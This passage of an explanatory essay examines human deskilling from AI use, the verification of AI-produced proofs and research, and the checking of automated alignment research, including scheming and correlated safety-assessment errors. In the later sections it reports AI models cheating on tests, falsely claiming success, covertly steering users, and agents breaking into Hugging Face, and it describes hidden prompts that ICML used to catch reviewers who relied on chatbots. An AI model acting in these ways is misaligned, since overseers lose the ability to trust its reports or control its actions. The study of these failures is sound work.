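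Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would also fit the speed of the Polish decline, since doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are more likely to become less attentive within three months than to forget what an adenoma looks like.

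There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring because detection without AI did not decline. But that study lasted three years, so doctors could have improved for other reasons. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors write that they meant it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

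### Learning a new skill with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

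The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although it is about 15 per cent of the total. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Someone who judged the two groups by their finished programs would therefore have preferred the AI group, even though it learned less.

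The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works, so the people who had to fix them probably learned from it.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may have been more motivated or better programmers to begin with.

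Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. The experiment lasted about an hour, though, and participants didn't need to know Trio for their jobs, so it can't show how much programmers would learn over months of real work.

The experiment also doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill someone used to have, and none of the participants had known Trio before. A lost skill can show up as a drop from earlier performance, and practice may restore it, but someone who never learned the skill has no earlier performance to compare with.

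Other recent studies give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics or reading did worse and gave up sooner without it. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a later loss nor a lasting benefit. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they had kept doing themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help. But people who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, which could also explain why they did worse.

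The largest study that *Epistemic Transfer* cites followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they took up AI, their homework scores rose but closed-book exam scores fell. A teacher who looked only at the homework would have thought the students were learning more. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between students.

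Better design may prevent the loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), AI users who received feedback meant to help them decide what to delegate scored close to people who had worked without AI on a later unaided test. They did not score higher, so using AI had not improved their own skill. Most of these studies measure how well people do a task themselves, not how well they judge someone else's work. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the datasets with millions of AI conversations don't measure learning, and the experiments that do have about a thousand participants at most.

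### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer." It argues that as agents do more, people look for evidence and question what they see less often, so their critical skills fade. They also lose track of what the system is doing because they rarely have to step in. They then approve its work more readily, and if developers train on those approvals, the system learns to produce work that is easy to approve.

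The paper has no new data, and the studies it cites support some of these steps better than others. Its evidence for the decline in skills comes from research into various kinds of automation and sustained AI use. This includes early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but brain activity during a task doesn't show whether someone's judgement is worse afterwards.

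The paper cites evidence that people who supervise AI take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and reports from developers who find supervising it tedious. This shows that people supervise badly, but not that they used to do it better. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". Wen and colleagues' experiment on training for approval is relevant to part of it, but the training changed the model's answers rather than the evaluators' abilities, and critics dispute how far the result applies to normal training.

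Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, which its user is expected to authorise while following a plan with many steps. That is a good reason to expect supervision to be hard, but it doesn't show that people lose skill, because supervision could get harder even if their skills stayed the same.

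### Where will the next reviewers come from?

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will retire. Senior reviewers usually start as juniors who do the work themselves and have their mistakes corrected. If AI does the junior work, employers may hire fewer beginners, or the beginners they hire may learn less.

Suppose a company has 100 senior reviewers, four of whom leave every year after 25 years in the job, and a beginner needs ten years of training to become a senior reviewer. If the company stops hiring beginners today, it can still promote four people a year from those already in training, so it will have 100 reviewers for the next decade. After that, the number falls by four a year. If the company then starts hiring beginners again, it has to wait ten years for the first new reviewer.

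If the company keeps hiring but its beginners delegate most of their work, the shortage may never appear in the staff numbers, because the company will still have 100 people with the title of senior reviewer even though fewer of them will be able to find a hidden fault. Losing that ability could matter a great deal, since advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did in the experiment with planted defects. Nobody has yet spent long enough following a generation of programmers who learned with AI agents to measure the loss.

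Employment figures for young workers can give an early warning, but junior hiring may also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, remote work may make beginners harder to train, so employers could hire fewer of them. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should also fall in remote jobs that AI does badly. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should fall in jobs that AI does well, even when they are done on site. Software development is easy to do from home and heavily exposed to AI, so a fall in junior hiring there is consistent with both explanations. Employment figures also don't show how much the beginners who are hired are learning.

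### Are calculators and compilers a fair comparison?

People have handed skills over to machines before without losing control of the results. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that AI may shift doctors' skills to other tasks rather than destroy them. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that pooled research on earlier technologies provides evidence against the fear of deskilling.

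The letter gives no evidence that the Polish doctors redirected their attention in this way. Another letter in the same exchange cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings.

Compilers are perhaps the best precedent in software. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers took over that work, and most programmers today couldn't read the instructions they produce, yet few people think software is out of control because of it. This worked for three reasons that may not carry over to AI agents.

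A programming language has exact rules, so someone who understands the source code knows what the compiled program should do. A request in English leaves many decisions to the agent, and rereading the request doesn't reveal how the agent made them. Compilers also have faults, but so many programmers use the same compiler that someone is likely to notice a fault, and specialists can fix it for everyone. An agent may write a program that nobody else will ever run, so there would be no other users to find its faults. Programmers who use a compiler also still practise working out what a program should do and why it fails. An agent can take over that thinking too, and then the people who must judge its work no longer get that practice.

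A calculator is like a compiler in this respect. Someone who has forgotten long division can rely on a calculator as long as she knows which calculation to do and can tell when an answer is absurd. AI-written software would be more like these cases if it came with a machine-checked proof.

For most work that people now delegate to AI, the autopilot is the better comparison, because the human has to take over when something goes wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues cite the autopilot as a success, but Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which automation weakened pilots' manual skills. Flying can become safer overall while pilots get worse at flying by hand, which is one reason airlines make them practise in simulators.

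Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separately measuring doctors' performance with and without it. Periods without AI may be hard to enforce elsewhere. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about a quarter in the second.

People may well develop new supervision skills, but using AI doesn't seem to be enough to build them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people did, though they did better after seeing their first results. Unlike a pilot in a simulator, who finds out about a mistake within minutes, a programmer who approves a silent defect may never learn of it.

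## Can scientists tell whether AI-produced research is right?

Scientists can tell whether AI-produced research is right when they have a fast test that doesn't depend on whoever produced the result. Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to having such a test. For most other research, only the few people who know the question well can tell, and they may need days or months.

### What does a proof assistant certify?

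A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. OpenAI uses one called Lean. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. A small core program accepts each step only if it follows, under fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions and what Lean has already accepted. An author who can't fill in a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released formal proofs for ten long-standing problems that contained no "sorry".

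Passing Lean's check is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than passing a test suite is that code is correct. Lean can accept an invalid proof only if its core program has a fault or somebody has added a false axiom, and outsiders can look for both. The weak point is the translation into Lean's language, because Lean can't check that the translated statement matches the original.

The twin prime conjecture states that for every whole number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Someone might enter it in Lean as "for every *n* there is a *p* such that, if *p* is larger than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime". Lean would accept a very short proof that sets *p* = 0. Zero is never larger than *n*, so the "if" condition is never met and the statement is true. The proof is valid, but it proves a different statement from the twin prime conjecture.

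A person therefore still has to read the theorem and its definitions to judge whether they express what the author meant, but can skip the proof, which is usually by far the longest part.

Lean also can't show whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, didn't know about. Bloom corrected the claim at once. A formal proof would not have exposed the mistake, because the solutions could all have been correct.

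### The proof that referees could not certify

Mathematicians faced a proof too large to referee long before AI wrote any. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. His proof ran to some 300 pages, plus extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right but could not certify it, because they could not check all the calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

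Hales had meanwhile started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. His team finished in 2014, 16 years after the announcement, and the 22 authors published their account in 2017. They found and fixed some errors in the written version, none of which invalidated the proof.

The Kepler case shows that a machine can check a proof with more certainty than referees can. But Hales's team formalised an argument that people had devised and studied for years, whereas AI systems can now produce a formal proof before anyone understands the argument.

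### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI says it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another AI model took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

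In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed checking, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

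In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check covers only the Lean proof, not the paper's argument. Anyone who wants to use a step from page 90 of the paper has to verify it separately. Readers might never have known this if Hansen's team hadn't compared the two, because a Lean check can succeed whether or not the accompanying paper contains the same argument.

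### What became of the 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Lean had checked 300 main results, about 42 per cent of the total, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

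OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. This affects how reliable the early count of errors is, because an internal audit could have covered the whole collection, but outsiders could have read only a small part of it in a day.

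The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are 2 per cent of the total, but they include only those in which somebody had found a problem by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one that Lean had verified.

By late November, OpenAI had corrected more manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority, which Lean had not checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician's colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own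 favourite problems.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manuscripts an independent expert has read from start to finish. If each of the roughly 420 without a Lean proof takes an expert two weeks, reading them all would take one person about 16 years. Many people can share the work, but each manuscript needs someone from its own speciality, who would have to put other work aside.

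Other researchers may build on the results before anyone finishes checking them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's seven problems, had simplified his work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. If the proof is wrong, work that depends on it may fail too, as two of the withdrawn manuscripts did because of a mistake in a third.

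Mathematicians have suggested ways to make the checking easier. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. These failures make no difference to a result with a sound Lean proof, but they would help readers judge the others. An unchecked proof deserves more trust if it comes from a model that usually either solves the problem or reports failure than if it comes from one that often wrongly reports success.

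OpenAI did the opposite with its next major claim. On 26 October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, also on the Clay Institute's list, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists was convinced it was correct. Keeping a proof private spares other mathematicians many unchecked pages, but it also prevents them from finding an error.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru also repeats a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof. The report names neither the researchers nor their method, so it is weak support for such a major claim.

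### When the authors of the real paper read the AI's version

No proof assistant exists for most of empirical science. An experiment can run perfectly and produce accurate numbers, and the conclusion drawn from them can still be wrong.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI-produced research graded by people who were unusually well placed to judge it. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for experiments. They also had web access, but could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' write-ups on the six-point scale that a leading AI conference uses.

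One question was whether people can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each trait by changing the model's internal numbers. The agent's paper on this got 2 out of 6, a "reject". The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate on new data. That paper got 1, a "strong reject".

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty equipment set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented data to make their conclusions more attractive. A reviewer who only reran the code would have found nothing wrong. The original authors' objections were about which conclusions the experiments could support.

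| What the agent's paper offered | What the original authors saw in it |
|---|---|
| Several signals inside the model had failed to detect trouble, so no such signal would work | A few failures do not rule out every other signal |
| A recommended alarm that beat two established methods | Earlier papers already contained the method, and it had beaten the others only on artificial data |
| A comparison with one of those established methods | The agent had written its own version of the method although the original code was public |
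| Evidence that training had changed a model's personality traits | The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait |

Any careful reader can see some of these faults, but others require knowing the field. A reviewer has to know the earlier papers to recognise that the recommended alarm was old, and what real data look like to judge whether the artificial data were a fair test. When the second agent's method was tried on real data, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing).

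Both papers had visible flaws, though. The writing was dense, both exceeded the page limit, and one had no charts in its main text. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The AI reviewers listed the fatal faults among many minor ones without giving them enough weight, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

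Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AIs had only bad papers to judge. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have matched the AI reviewers' promising results.

The experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A run with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults, but stronger models have appeared since. The result is better evidence about how to judge such work than about what AI can do today. Grading the papers required people who had spent months on the same question, and very few research questions have such people available.

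### The robot laboratory's new materials

A dispute from 2023 shows what can happen when software judges an experiment's outcome. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make compounds that computer models had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target. In *Nature*, the team reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

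Chemists who examined the published X-ray data disputed the lab's claims within days. In a 2024 paper, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues checked each product and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged differently from the prediction.

In the predicted crystals, each element has its own fixed positions, but in many real ones, two elements share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Because the prediction allowed only for fixed positions, the software found a good match to the wrong structure, and it made this kind of mistake repeatedly.

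The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. Critics didn't dispute that the robots worked. The critics caught the mistake quickly because the team had published its data and a specialist can reanalyse an X-ray pattern without repeating the experiment.

### Can peer review keep up?

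Journals and conferences usually send a paper to a few reviewers, who have a few hours to review it and no access to the laboratory. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

Peer review was unreliable before AI wrote papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

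Someone who can produce papers easily can get past a noisy check by submitting many of them. If a bad paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 different ones has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop in 2025, with the organisers' knowledge, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana disclosed all three, but a less open company could report only the success.

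Reviewers also have more to read. ICLR, another large AI conference, received about 11,600 submissions for 2025 and more than 19,000 for 2026. Some of that increase comes from the growth of the field, so it doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote.

Some reviewers have also delegated their reading to AI. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. The organisers of another conference, ICML 2026, hid instructions in the submitted papers that a chatbot would follow but a person would not notice. This caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and the organisers rejected roughly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted. The method could only catch reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file, so it probably missed others.

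Reviewers may check little of a paper, judging by the invented references they miss. GPTZero, another seller of detection software, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1 per cent of the papers it scanned. Several reviewers had approved each paper, though looking up a reference takes only a minute. A false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but reviewers who miss one are unlikely to have noticed a subtle fault in the data.

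### How long do errors last?

Peer review is only the first check on a published result. Other scientists may later fail to reproduce it, or build something on it that doesn't work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology.

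Even physicists can take a long time. In the nineteenth century most of them believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, an example that Bowkis and colleagues use. It took an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to make them give it up. What matters is how soon a decisive test is available. If an AI system proposes a faster way to sort data, anyone can time it the same afternoon. If it proposes that a teaching method raises people's earnings at 40, nobody can test that directly for decades, and by then a great many other studies may have relied on it. (For AI-produced research on AI safety, waiting for a failure may itself be dangerous.)

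Science done entirely by people also let plenty of errors through. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 studies published in 2008. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions did. A similar project in experimental economics replicated 11 of 18 studies. In cancer biology, a team planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, often because the original papers left out necessary details. The effects it found were typically 85 per cent smaller than the original ones.

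A failed repetition doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the second study may have been too small or its conditions too different. Still, these figures show that the research system did not work reliably before AI, and an AI system whose psychology findings were right half the time might do no worse than the journals did.

But the same figures are a reason to worry about a rapid increase in output. Hundreds of researchers took almost four years to repeat 100 psychology studies from a single year. If AI multiplies the number of studies while the number of repetitions stays the same, a smaller share of studies will be repeated.

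AI could also make it easier to repeat studies. Kirgis and colleagues, citing related work, note that agents have become much better at reproducing published computer studies from the original data and code. Reproducing a study this way would catch calculation mistakes and some invented results. It would not have caught the problems in the two rejected papers, whose results anyone could reproduce. In psychology or medicine, truly repeating a study also requires collecting data from new participants or patients, and AI can't shorten a five-year trial.

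## Who can check AI-produced research on AI safety?

People can check AI-produced safety research when a test can score the result, but nobody can reliably check the most important conclusion, that the next AI system is safe to use. If that conclusion is wrong, the first sign could be serious harm from a system already in use.

AI companies still want AI to do much of this work, called *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that there are far more promising research directions than people to follow them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that AI models already help to build their successors, so alignment research could fall behind unless it gets the same help.

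### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues, who all worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain. It starts with an AI system, Agent 0, that people have confirmed is not *scheming*, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to make Agent 1 safe and to gather evidence about it. They finish with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, and one of its jobs is to help assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

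Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if Agent 0 isn't scheming, because its research could look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices. The company would then release a dangerous system that it sincerely believes is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 might be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make Agent 1 safe, in which case everyone would know.

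Companies are still near the start of this chain. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that people make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but AI agents already create many of the tests and summarise and filter the findings. They doubt that human approval always reflects human judgement. In a trial they cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. However, that agent was deliberately steering them, and some would presumably have chosen the same option without it.

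### What makes the assessment hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A safety assessment depends on several such tasks. The second condition matters because some tasks are easy to judge without written criteria. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photo, though nobody can fully define what a bus looks like.

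Researchers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they test its safety with proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. They must then judge how reliably a good result predicts the powerful system's behavior in conditions it hasn't met.

Proxies have already missed important problems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish commercial models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) studies an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Standard tests did not measure most of the behaviours involved, and safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. The study's researchers could provoke these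 behaviours in their own tests only because they knew what to look for.

Someone also has to combine many results into one probability. Suppose the next system is dangerous, and three studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If the only thing that can go wrong is an assumption they all share, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The table also shows two cases in between. Its last column gives the probability that the system is dangerous after all three studies find no danger, assuming a starting probability of 50 per cent and no false alarms.

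| Part of each study's 10% risk that comes from a shared flaw | Chance that all three miss the danger | Chance that the system is dangerous after three clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| All | 10% | 9.1% |

Even an unlikely shared flaw can make the estimate far too low. In the second row, the shared assumption has only a 1 per cent chance of being false, yet the chance of missing the danger is about ten times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Adding more studies that share the assumption can't bring the chance of missing the danger below 1 per cent.

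Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour. Each paper can be correct within its stated uncertainty, and a safety assessment based on all ten can still be badly overconfident. Software checks can also miss the same faults, but researchers can measure how often this happens by running the checks on programs they know to be faulty. Nobody has a collection of dangerous, highly capable AI systems on which to measure how often safety studies fail together.

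The overlap can also change from one generation of AI systems to the next. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgement about which ones are important.

### Are AI researchers' errors harder to find than human ones?

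Human researchers also make mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find.

Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. If reviewers usually catch bad statistics but seldom ask whether a test scenario is realistic, an agent can learn to get the statistics right and keep using unrealistic scenarios. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

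Agents that are copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the system that scored their training overrated one way of measuring honesty, they may all prefer it, whereas human researchers with different backgrounds might disagree. The volume of research is also a problem, because 2,000 papers form almost two million pairs that could share a hidden assumption. People may also be unable to follow some arguments at all, such as those that rely on a pattern that an AI system found in vast amounts of data and that matches no human concept.

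The damage could spread once agents design their own safety measures. If researchers trained and selected later systems using a flawed measure, everything that depends on that measure would inherit the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the difference between human and AI errors, and they claim only that AI-produced research *could* contain more errors after human review. Current models do cut corners. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases. But many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, as were several faults in the two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade. An unfamiliar mistake may also be hard to find only the first time. Once someone has noticed the problem with the file name, a simple search can find it in every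 other project.

### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

Automated researchers have done best on alignment problems where there is already a way to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

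The score for each problem came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one was closed by training. A rise from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also disqualified methods that measurably harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

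For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers applied their selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. An automated audit found an improvement in almost every comparison. It tested the models in conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and its results were not used to choose the methods. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise.

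These results show that the agents reduced the misbehaviour, which is a lower standard than making a model safe. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

That comparison was uneven. The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods got scores that differed only by luck, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

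Chen and colleagues do not treat the experiment as a direct comparison between agents and human researchers. It shows that agents with quick feedback can find good methods cheaply. The model cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving agents a starting idea from a human did not improve their results. But people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether agents are good at deciding what to measure.

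The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, confirmed these cases, so it could have missed tricks it would not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

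One smaller experiment came closer to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on the automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agents were optimising the audit score itself, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

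### Does this work for problems without a score?

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of going beyond those problems. (The blog version has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) New or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark to optimise. Other kinds may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt at mitigation slow and expensive.

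The two papers are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues show that agents can improve a model's results on proxies broadly enough that the model passes tests the agents haven't seen. Bowkis and colleagues ask what those results show about a more capable system in real use. A model that passes all ten sets of tests could still misbehave in a way that nobody has thought to test.

### The case for automating anyway

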